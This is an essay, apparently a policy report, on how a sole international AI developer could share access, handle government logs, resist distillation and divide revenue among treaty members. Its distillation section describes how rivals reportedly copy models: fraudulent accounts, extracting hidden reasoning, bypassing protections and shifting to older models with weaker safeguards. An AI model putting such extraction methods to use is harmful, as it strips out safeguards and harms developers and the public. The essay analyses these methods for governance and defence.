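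Under a rule based on trust, the developer would consider how likely each applicant is to misuse the model or lose control of the account. Under a rule based on need, it would consider how much harm would follow if the applicant went without. Under a rule based on membership, it would only check whether the applicant's state had joined the treaty and kept to it. The results might look like this:

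| Applicant | Trust | Need | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | Newest model with safeguards | Newest model without biology safeguards | Older model or finished products |
| Defence ministry | Newest model with safeguards | Newest model without cyber safeguards | Newest model without cyber safeguards |
| Bank | Newest model without cyber safeguards | Newest model without cyber safeguards | Newest model without cyber safeguards |
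| Student | Newest model with safeguards | Older model | Newest model without cyber safeguards |

Only the bank gets the same answer every time, because it has a lot to lose, it can afford good security and its government has signed the agreement.

The health ministry has the most urgent need, but its laboratories and accounts may be poorly protected, and a model that can design a vaccine may also help to design a virus. A trusted laboratory could instead do the work for the ministry. Anthropic already permits something similar in cybersecurity, where an approved firm can use the model for its customers if they receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

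The defence ministry would probably guard its account better than any of the others. But its job may include attacking foreign networks, and if a neighbouring country uses the same software, a flaw in the ministry's own network is also a flaw in the neighbour's. The developer therefore cannot lift the safeguards for defensive work without also making attacks easier.

As the student example shows, membership is not enough, because a treaty between states gives the developer no information about individual citizens. Somebody has to vet them. Anthropic is more generous to students than the need column is, since an individual researcher with a valid identity document can apply for Defense Access, which allows them to analyse malicious software.

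States that had given up their frontier programmes would insist on membership as the basis for access, because they would see access as owed to them in return for those programmes. They would have reason to object to a rule based on trust, because the developer could later reinterpret who counted as trusted. In June 2026, several European governments and the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) says allies will have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases".

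A workable treaty would probably combine the rules. It could guarantee every member the newest model with its safeguards on, lift those safeguards only for trusted applicants, and give priority to those with the greatest need when compute is short. Applicants would also need to be able to appeal to a body other than the developer. The founding member's defence ministry would get less than it expected. This is a problem because a state with a powerful defence ministry is often one that could have kept its own frontier programme.

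### Quotas, auctions and prices

The developer may not have enough computing power to serve every trustworthy applicant. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic wanted to extend access to Mythos Preview from roughly 50 organisations to 120, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* gives two reasons, the risk of misuse and Anthropic's shortage of computing power. Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*, which summarises a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, adds that officials reportedly worried about having too little computing power left for the US government's own use. Smaller members of an international organisation would fear that the most powerful government would likewise be served first.

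Under a quota, each state gets a fixed amount of use, so it can plan ahead and cannot be outbid. But it is hard to decide how large each quota should be. Equal quotas for all states would give a resident of Luxembourg roughly 2,000 times as much use as a resident of India, while quotas based on population would leave Luxembourg with too little for a single large research project. Unused quotas would go to waste unless states could trade them, but if they could, a government short of cash might sell its share to a richer one and leave its own hospitals without access.

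In an auction, compute goes to whoever will pay the most, and the developer earns money. But how much bidders will pay depends on how much money they have. A hedge fund looking for a slight trading advantage could outbid a ministry fighting an epidemic. The developer could limit this by auctioning only the compute left after the quotas. It could also charge more for faster service, as Anthropic does when it runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price.

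A flat price has a similar problem, because it takes a larger share of income in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues' 2025 report counts a country as low- or middle-income if its national income per person was $14,005 or less in 2023. A subscription of, say, $20 a month would cost 1.7% of the average income at the top of that range, and 24% in a country with an average income of $1,000.

Serious work costs far more than a subscription. Developers charge for it by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5 in June. Writing a million tokens a day would still cost $14,600 a year, more than the average income in any low- or middle-income country as defined above.

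The developer could instead tie the price to income. If everyone paid 1.7% of their country's average income for the subscription, a user in the $1,000 country would pay $17 a year instead of $240. But cheap accounts would attract buyers from rich countries, so the developer would have to check identities and cap each account's use. Richer members would also have to cover the difference between the price and the cost of running the model.

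Income-based prices don't help people whom the developer excludes. Dennis and colleagues noted in 2025 that the main chatbots were already available in most countries. The American restrictions of 2026 applied to the strongest models. In June, they depended on the user's nationality, so a foreigner living in the United States could lose access too. A treaty that promised access to "member states" would need to specify whether it meant people in their territory or their citizens.

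### Monitoring and state secrets

The questions a government asks a model can be as sensitive as its files. If a finance ministry asks what would happen after a devaluation, or a defence ministry asks how long its ammunition would last, anyone who reads the log can guess what the ministry is planning. A sole developer would hold such logs for many governments, some of them rivals.

Attackers can spread a harmful project over many sessions and accounts, some of them stolen, so a system that deleted each exchange immediately would miss the pattern. Anthropic therefore introduced a rule in June to keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. Each time a person looks at the data, Anthropic records it in a log that reviewers cannot alter. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The legal exception would worry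 a foreign ministry. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now "adjacent concepts".

Banks and other regulated businesses objected to the rule, and some customers got exemptions. Anthropic also worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, which it planned to introduce in phases this autumn. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the logs can stay in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans them and sends any warning to the customer's staff. This suits a bank that worries about a dishonest employee or a stolen password. It helps much less if the customer is the danger, since a defence ministry preparing a cyberattack would receive the warning about its own attack. The classifiers could still block individual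 requests, but nobody outside the ministry would investigate the pattern of requests.

OpenAI's version, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), gives the developer slightly more information. Automated checks report an alert's category and severity to the company but hide the text behind it. The company can then act on the alert, and a customer who wants to appeal can choose to disclose more. A sole developer would need something like this to enforce its rules against governments. But if a country's defence laboratory kept setting off warnings about pathogens, the other members would learn a great deal from the alerts alone. A government that had done nothing wrong might then have to reveal a secret to show that it had followed the rules.

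The scanning software also has to read the text somewhere. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes confidential computing and remote attestation. With confidential computing, a chip processes data in a sealed area that the machine's operator cannot read. With remote attestation, the chip issues a signed statement of which software it is running, which a ministry could check before sending anything. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the remaining challenges. The ministry would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which might well be in a rival state. It could avoid all this by running the model in its own building, but then it would have physical access to the weights.

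A treaty could add legal protection for the developer's logs. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes the UN's archives inviolable wherever they are. If the logs had the same status, no court or police force in the host country could lawfully demand them. The developer could also follow Estonia, which keeps copies of important government databases in Luxembourg under an agreement that gives the data centre protections similar to an embassy's.

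These arrangements protect the logs from the host country but not from the developer's own members. Governments with a seat on its board might ask for the logs, and staff might pass them to their home countries out of loyalty. The treaty would have to forbid both kinds of disclosure. It would also have to set up a tribunal, because if the developer had the same immunity from lawsuits as the UN, a ministry whose secrets leaked could not sue it in an ordinary court. Even then, a tribunal could not undo a leak, and legal immunity would not protect the logs from spies.

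Many defence ministries would therefore keep their most sensitive questions away from the newest model, regardless of the treaty's terms, and use a weaker one on their own computers. Their countries would then benefit least from access in defence, the field where they lose the most by giving up a national frontier programme.

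## Copying the developer's models through their outputs

Hosted access keeps the weights on the developer's computers, but users can save every answer they receive. With enough saved answers, a government or company could train its own model to behave like the developer's, a technique called distillation. If it worked well enough, a state could break the monopoly without stealing weights or doing a training run on the scale the treaty forbids.

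### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The teacher answers a large number of prompts, and training then adjusts the student's weights until its answers resemble the teacher's. The method is legitimate, and according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for their customers.

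A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the standard form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. It does so by reducing a number called the loss, here the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

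L = Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · ln[pₜ(v) / qₜ(v)]

pₜ(v) is the teacher's probability for token v at position t in the answer, and qₜ(v) is the student's. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher assigns 90% to "Canberra" and 10% to "Sydney", while the student assigns 50% to each. The loss at this position is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the student also assigned them 90% and 10%.

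An outsider usually sees only the text, not the probabilities. The simpler form of the loss therefore uses only the token yₜ that the teacher actually wrote:

L = −Σₜ ln qₜ(yₜ)

If the teacher wrote "Canberra" and the student gave that answer a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Averaged over many answers, this loss equals the divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the student, so training on text and training on probabilities push the student towards the same probabilities. Text carries less information per answer than probabilities do, so the copier needs more answers. A developer can therefore slow copying by hiding its model's probabilities, but this does not prevent it.

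Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is especially useful for training because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the result.

### What a copy costs

Suppose a copier collects 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each. Those 20 billion tokens would cost $500,000 at $25 per million, or $800,000 at the $40 per million that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. The prompts would add a little to either figure.

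Training on the answers could be cheaper than buying them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each parameter, or number in the model's weights. Training a student model with 100 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would therefore take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. This would cost about $17,000 on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. A real project would cost several times more, since engineers rarely get a training run right on the first attempt.

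Training a frontier model from scratch costs far more. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimate in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the hardware and energy for training GPT-4 cost about $40 million. They found that such costs had grown 2.4-fold a year and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Under the chip assumptions above, a run at Forethought's proposed limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion, at least 1,700 times as much as the answers and the student's training combined.

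That comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the student has to start from a base model that somebody else has paid for. The Chinese company DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is also incomplete. DeepSeek said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. An American government advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls the figure misleading because it also leaves out data that DeepSeek had distilled from American models. At the prices above, 20 billion tokens of such data would add about 9% to 14% to the $5.6 million. The copier saves more by not having to develop the teacher.

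### Why a monopoly might be vulnerable

Distillation would seriously threaten a sole developer if all of the following were true:

1. The answers carry enough of the teacher's ability to make a much better student.
2. A rival can collect enough of them.
3. The rival has a good base model and the compute to train it further.
4. Inspectors fail to stop that training.

A rival that trained a model on the sole developer's outputs would have a model close to the developer's, on its own computers and without the developer's safeguards. There is good evidence that training on a model's answers transfers its ability, although not all of it.

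### What the student learns

Early copies were disappointing. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the copies improved little or not at all on tasks that the collected answers did not cover. They reproduced ChatGPT's confident style but little of its knowledge. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than more copied answers would.

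Stronger base models and written-out reasoning have changed this. In January 2025 DeepSeek published something close to a controlled comparison of copying and practice, using an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. When DeepSeek trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and gets a score for each attempt, it solved 47% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for school students. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model on examples generated by its own much larger model R1, it solved 72.6%, close to the 79.8% that R1 itself solved.

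Copying a model's abilities can also take very few examples. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a model of the same size on just 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. Its score on the same competition rose from 27% to 50%, though these percentages are rough because the competition has only 30 problems. The base model must already have known most of the mathematics, since a thousand examples would not teach a model a subject it had never read about, such as chemistry.

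Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports tests on more recent models, in which distillation could bring large gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. A student could also move closer to dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student. Blocking dangerous questions may therefore not be enough to prevent dangerous copies.

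It is harder to establish how closely the copies match the originals. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign copiers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)). He also wrote that their models appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Both statements can be true if a copy does well on standard tests but worse on unfamiliar work.

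The gap between open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones gives an upper limit on how long imitation takes. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap in hacking may have been somewhat longer in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and by the end of September it was warning that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), rivalled Mythos at hacking, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

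But a short gap does not prove that distillation closed it, because Chinese companies also employ excellent researchers who read the same papers as everyone else. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the American disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector. To measure this, somebody would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers. The gap also covers only released models, and the leading companies have stronger ones that outsiders cannot query.

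### Reports of copying by rivals

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. In a February report, it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report describes campaigns by seven and gives counts for five of them.

| Accused company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
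| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |

The total for September is about 190 million exchanges, or 19 times the number in the cost example. Not all of them were answers for a student to copy. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its own models.

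Other American companies have reported similar campaigns, with smaller numbers. Google reported an attack with 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In February OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs for distillation (The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*). On 30 September it accused people linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts. This is far fewer than Alibaba's 151 million, but if 1,000 examples of good reasoning can nearly double a score, even a small campaign may be worthwhile.

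Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, shared infrastructure and details in the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic cites the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

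The government advisory lists the American models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models", but several of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out months after R1, so DeepSeek cannot have used them to train the original versions. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, who formerly headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba did not respond to the newspaper that quoted him (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims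 against Chinese firm lack substance*), and DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters about OpenAI's memo. It is fair to call distillation normal, but that does not answer the charge that these companies used false identities and stolen payment cards to do it.

A Moonshot employee replied more specifically to American officials' claim that the company's Kimi K3 model copied Claude Fable 5. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Fable 5 had also been available for three days in June, before the American government's order closed it. More importantly, 15 days could be enough, because distillation can come at the end of training, when the base model is ready, and can take only days. Still, he has a point about Fable, because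 where Anthropic describes Moonshot's traffic in detail, it says that the vast majority went to Claude Opus, an older and weaker line of models.

Even allowing generously for self-interest, I think rivals can collect enough answers. A treaty could make this even easier, because a member state of the sole developer would be a legitimate customer, whereas these companies had no right to use Claude and had to hide. If 10,000 of the state's officials each received 8,000 tokens of answers per working day, they would accumulate 20 billion tokens in a year.

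### What the developer could do about it

By the same calculation, a usage limit low enough to prevent copying would also prevent a large ministry from using the model for its daily work. Limits would do more to stop a small company or a criminal group, which doesn't have enough users to explain so much traffic.

Identity checks work best against outsiders. Anthropic can require suspicious accounts to verify their identity and bans those that fail, but a member state would pass every check. The developer would then know whom to blame if it found a copy of its model, which might deter some governments.

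Hiding a model's reasoning deprives copiers of the most valuable training material. Claude shows users a summary instead, and Anthropic has added encryption and other protections as copiers found ways around earlier ones. Hiding the reasoning also makes the model's advice harder for honest users to check. A health ministry that sees only a summary, for example, has a harder time checking why the model recommended one vaccine over another.

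The developer can also look for patterns, such as tens of thousands of near-identical requests for data analysis from hundreds of accounts, any one of which would look ordinary alone. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign this way while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This kind of detection requires somebody to compare requests across accounts, which governments with secrets would want to prevent. If each ministry held the encryption keys to its own logs, the developer could easily miss a campaign spread over twenty ministries.

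A monopoly has one clear advantage against copying, which is that no competitor would offer a similar model with weaker safeguards. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it considered their safeguards weaker. A sole developer would therefore have to protect its own older models equally well. It could also reserve its newest model for vetted users, though it would then be sharing that model with fewer people. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which the general public cannot use.

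The American agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter their responses when they suspect distillation, so that the copier gets less out of them. This defence would be very harmful in a treaty. As with Fable 5's hidden limits, a hospital or finance ministry that was wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

Watermarking the outputs is less objectionable. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's wording that readers don't notice but a detector can find. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that officials are finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones (The AI Report's *US accuses China of AI theft*). A watermark cannot stop anyone from training on the text, but it could give a tribunal evidence afterwards, provided that independent experts had measured how often the detector was wrong. A model might also pick up the pattern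 without any deliberate copying, if its training data included marked text that other people had posted online.

Existing law does little to prevent this copying. Several experts whom Shen quotes argued that copying a model's output is not theft of intellectual property, because the output is not under copyright. A company can sue over a breach of its terms of use, but it would struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign firm if that firm's government opposed it. Lawfare doubted that the White House's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories. A treaty could work better, because the copier's own government would have agreed in advance to treat distillation as a breach and to a specific penalty for it.

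Copying through resold conversations may be the hardest kind to stop. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Those people were asking real questions for their own purposes, so Anthropic had nothing suspicious to detect. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) also considers direct campaigns easier to stop than this trade. A treaty could ban the resale of answers, but each member would have to police its own data vendors.

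### What a ban on large training runs would stop

If the developer cannot keep copiers from collecting its models' answers, the treaty's inspectors have to stop them from training on those answers. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so limits on chips also limit copying. This is truer of some stages of distillation than of others. The table below uses the same chip assumptions as before and compares the student model's training with the limits in three of the proposals.

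| Training run or limit | Compute in FLOP | H100 chips needed to finish in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²² | 35 |
| Lower limit in Bilge's draft treaty | 10²³ | 290 |
| MAGIC's limit | 10²⁴ | 2,900 |
| Base model like DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9,500 |
| Forethought's limit | 10²⁷ | 2.9 million |

The student's run falls below every limit. Thirty-five chips fit in one room, and no inspectorate could search every room that might hold them. A treaty could count the base model's compute towards the student's total, which would make the run illegal. But that rule would also apply to thousands of businesses that adapt open models for their own use, and inspectors would still have to find the chips.

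The ban has more effect on the base model. Bilge's and MAGIC's limits would forbid training a new one like DeepSeek-V3, and 9,500 chips are hard to hide. Copiers would have to use open-weight models that people had downloaded before the treaty, which nobody can take back. If Gudibande and colleagues are right that the base model matters most, these copies would fall further behind as the sole developer's models improved. Under Forethought's much higher limit, countries could legally keep building better base models, so the ban would do little to limit the quality of copies.

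This protection weakens as training takes less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed to train a base model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would fall below MAGIC's limit in about 14 months and below Bilge's in a little over three years, or sooner if the developer's training methods leaked. The treaty could lower its limits, but inspectors would then have to search for hundreds of chips instead of thousands, and more universities and ordinary companies would need permission for their work.

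Copying would be a particular risk for a slow and careful developer. Much of the case for a monopoly is that it could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. If copies trail the original by three to six months, as open-weight models have recently, they could catch up during the pause. The developer would then have to choose between moving on before it was ready and cutting back the access it had promised its members.

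## Formulas for dividing the revenues

A developer that had to cut back its members' access could still pay them money, which a government can spend on whatever it needs most. But a treaty that promised each member "a share" would have to specify what it was a share of. Otherwise, governments could easily agree to the same percentage and expect very different sums.

### Revenue, profit and what users gain

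Revenue is what customers pay the developer, and profit is what remains after the developer has paid its costs. Users gain the difference between what the model is worth to them and what they pay for it, which economists call consumer surplus. A hospital that would have paid up to $1 million for a year's use and got it for $200,000 gains $800,000, which does not appear in the developer's accounts.

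Other countries can receive much less from a share of profit than from the same share of revenue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September but made an operating loss of $567 million. A treaty that gave other countries 10% of revenue would have paid them $1.7 billion for the quarter, while one that gave them 10% of operating profit would have paid them nothing.

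"Profit" also has several meanings. Anthropic's operating loss included $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without them, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. By the company's own adjusted measure, which excludes both these charges and staff pay in shares, it made a profit of 15% of revenue. But its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

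| Measure, third quarter of 2026 | Amount | A 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit | About $2.55 billion | About $255 million |
| Operating result | –$567 million | Nothing |
| Net result | –$23.3 billion | Nothing |

The gap was even wider over the first nine months of the year. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, and attributes $94 billion of the loss to an accounting adjustment.

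Even if it never issued convertible notes, a sole developer could eliminate its profit by hiring more staff, building another data centre or paying generous prices to suppliers in an influential member state. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and its suppliers will earn that money even if Anthropic makes no profit. A member state with a large chip industry might therefore care more about supply contracts than about dividends.

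A share of revenue is much harder to manipulate than a share of profit. But the developer would owe it even in unprofitable years, and would then have to borrow, raise its prices or ask its members for more capital. In the early years, some members might be paying for their own dividends.

### How the price decides who gains

Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, slightly more than its operating loss. Its customers kept that money. Nolan suggests that cheaper competitors may have forced the cuts. A developer without competitors could keep its prices up and pay the money out as a dividend, so its choice of price would already divide much of the gain between users and owners.

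Suppose that one unit of use costs the developer $20 to supply. At a price of $20, users would buy 80 million units, and they would buy one million fewer for each dollar above that. The most any user would pay for a unit is $100. A profit-maximizing monopoly would charge $60.

| Price per unit | Units sold | Developer's profit | Users' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 80 million | $0 | $3,200 million | $3,200 million |
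| $60 | 40 million | $1,600 million | $800 million | $2,400 million |

The higher price brings in $1,600 million to share but costs users $2,400 million. The $800 million difference, which dividends cannot recover, is the loss to people who stop using the model because they value it at less than $60, though at more than it costs to supply.

Some members would still prefer the higher price. Suppose the developer divides its profit among members by population, and each country's users bear the loss in proportion to their use. A rich country with 30% of the use and 4% of the world's people loses $720 million from the higher price and gets back $64 million in dividends. A poor country with 1% of the use and 5% of the people loses $24 million and gets $80 million. Members would therefore have to negotiate prices and dividends together, since a government cannot tell what a dividend is worth until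 it knows how much its own users will pay towards it.

This calculation probably understates what cheap access is worth to the poor country. It measures the value of each use by what the user can pay, so a clinic with a tiny budget counts for little even if the model saves lives there. A country that can't afford to use the model now may also fail to develop the skills and businesses that would have made the model useful later.

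### Six ways to divide a dividend

Once the developer has a sum to distribute, it needs a key, meaning a rule that fixes each state's share.

| Key | A state's share depends on | States that do well | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | How much capital it provided | Rich ones | Those without capital get nothing |
| Use | How much of the service it buys | Those with large digital economies | It pays most to those who already benefit most |
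| Equal shares | Being a state | Very small ones | It ignores how many people live there |
| Population | How many people live there | Very large ones | It treats a rich country like a poor one |
| Need | Poverty, disease or other hardship | Poor ones | Governments will dispute the measure |
| Compensation | The value of the programme it gave up | Leading AI powers | The claimant knows the value best and will exaggerate it |

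A developer that has to raise capital would find it hard to omit the investment key, because few governments would put up hundreds of billions of dollars without expecting a return. It could more easily omit the other keys, which divide money among states that may have contributed none.

The need key requires a number for how strongly poverty should count. One way is to multiply each country's population by (1/y)ᵉ, where y is its average income and e is an exponent that the members choose, and then divide the money in proportion to the results. If two countries have equal populations and average incomes of $1,000 and $14,000, they receive the same amount when e is 0. The poorer country receives 3.7 times as much as the richer one when e is 0.5, and 14 times as much when e is 1. Economists cannot determine the correct exponent, because it depends on how much the members care about inequality.

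Compensation is the formula that best fits an agreement to have a sole developer, because it pays states for what they give up. But the value of a frontier programme is hard to determine. Its past costs are a poor guide to its prospects, and it may be losing money now even if investors expect large profits later. Compensation could also encourage governments to start programmes in order to be paid for stopping them. Negotiators could reduce this problem by counting only programmes that existed on some earlier date, although a state that was about to start one would then complain that it got nothing.

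### Intelsat's shares, returns and prices

In 1964 the founders of Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought bases its plan, gave each member a quota based mainly on its international telephone traffic. The quota determined the member's votes and its share of the costs and returns. The annex to UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61.0%, the United Kingdom 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the American share at 60.1%, but the quotas in the annex add up to 100% only with 61.0%.) The initial cost estimate was $200 million, so the United States owed $122 million and the Vatican, with 0.05%, owed $100,000.

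The founders settled the definition of "use" partly by negotiation. According to Forethought, they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of places like Hawaii and Guam. With AI, members would have to decide whether to count tokens, computing time or money spent. Countries that mostly used small, cheap models would have a larger share by tokens than by money.

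Intelsat's committee of members set a charge for each unit of satellite use. As a rule, the charge had to cover running costs, repayment of the capital and a return on it. Intelsat credited the repayment and the return to members according to their quotas, so members who paid to use the satellites also received money back as owners.

The permanent agreement, INTELSAT (1971), tied each member's investment share to its actual use and provided for the shares to be recalculated every year. As long as the two shares matched, members could not profit at each other's expense, and they had much less reason to quarrel over the price. For example, if the charges included $100 million in return on capital, a member with 10% of the use would pay $10 million of that and, because it also owned 10% of the organisation, get $10 million back. If that return doubled, the member would pay and get back $20 million.

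A sole AI developer could copy Intelsat's practice of tying each member's investment share to its use, but its heaviest users would then have to provide most of the capital. A poor country that started to use AI widely would have to pay for its growing share of the investment. Intelsat let members request a smaller share if others were willing to take on more. The same rule would reduce what the poor country had to pay, but part of its return would go to the members that took on larger shares.

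The American share fell as other countries joined. Under the 1964 agreement, new members could take up to 17% in total, which would still have left the United States with 50.6%. The 1971 agreement capped each governor's vote at 40% of the board's total and divided any excess equally among the other governors. The cap applied only to votes, so the United States could still own more than 40% and collect returns on its full share.

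Intelsat also had to charge all users the same rate for the same type of service. So when other satellite systems and undersea cables began to compete with it in rich countries, it had to lower its prices everywhere. Forethought thinks prices in developing countries would otherwise have been much higher. The equal-rate rule was part of the reason rich countries stopped supporting the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

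A uniform price like Intelsat's might well hurt poor countries in the case of AI. Poor countries had few alternatives to Intelsat's satellites, so a seller free to set its own prices could have charged them more than rich countries, which had cables. With only one AI developer, no country could buy frontier AI elsewhere. The developer would probably charge poor countries less because their customers could not pay as much, and a uniform price would prevent that discount. A maximum price would protect poor countries better, since the developer could still charge them less.

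### Forethought's split of $1,000 billion

Forethought proposes fixing most of the ownership in advance instead of tying it to use. The United States would own 52% of the organisation, and the other eight founders would together own 15%. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy 23% in stages. The last 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that keep to the ban and do not attack members. Half of this share would be divided equally between these countries and half by population.

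Suppose the developer makes a profit of $1,000 billion in one year and pays out all of it. There are 190 states, all in good standing, with 8.2 billion people between them. The United States has about 340 million people and the other founders have about 420 million.

| Recipients | Share | Amount | Per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $520 billion | About $1,530 |
| Eight other founders | 15% | $150 billion | About $360 |
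| Buyers of further shares | 23% | $230 billion | Depends on who buys |
| All states in good standing | 10% | $100 billion | About $12 on average |

Half of the last $100 billion, divided equally among 190 states, gives each state about $263 million. The other half, divided by 8.2 billion people, gives $6.10 per person.

A state of 100,000 people would receive $263 million plus $610,000, or about $2,640 per head. A state of 1.4 billion would receive $263 million plus $8.5 billion, or about $6.30 per head. The small state would get roughly 420 times as much per head as the large one, and considerably more than the United States. Members also qualify for this part, but it would add only about $7 per head to the American total.

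Equal shares per state make some sense as payment for keeping the ban, since a small country could host an illegal data centre as easily as a large one. But they are a very inefficient way to help people. Dennis and colleagues put the number of people in extreme poverty at nearly 700 million. If the whole $100 billion went to them, each would get about $143.

The founders have to invest in proportion to their equity, whereas the states in good standing apparently pay nothing for their 10%. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If the holders of the other 90% had to raise that sum, the United States would contribute $578 billion. A year with $1 trillion in profit would return $520 billion to the United States, or 90% of its contribution, so the free shares work like a 10% tax on investors.

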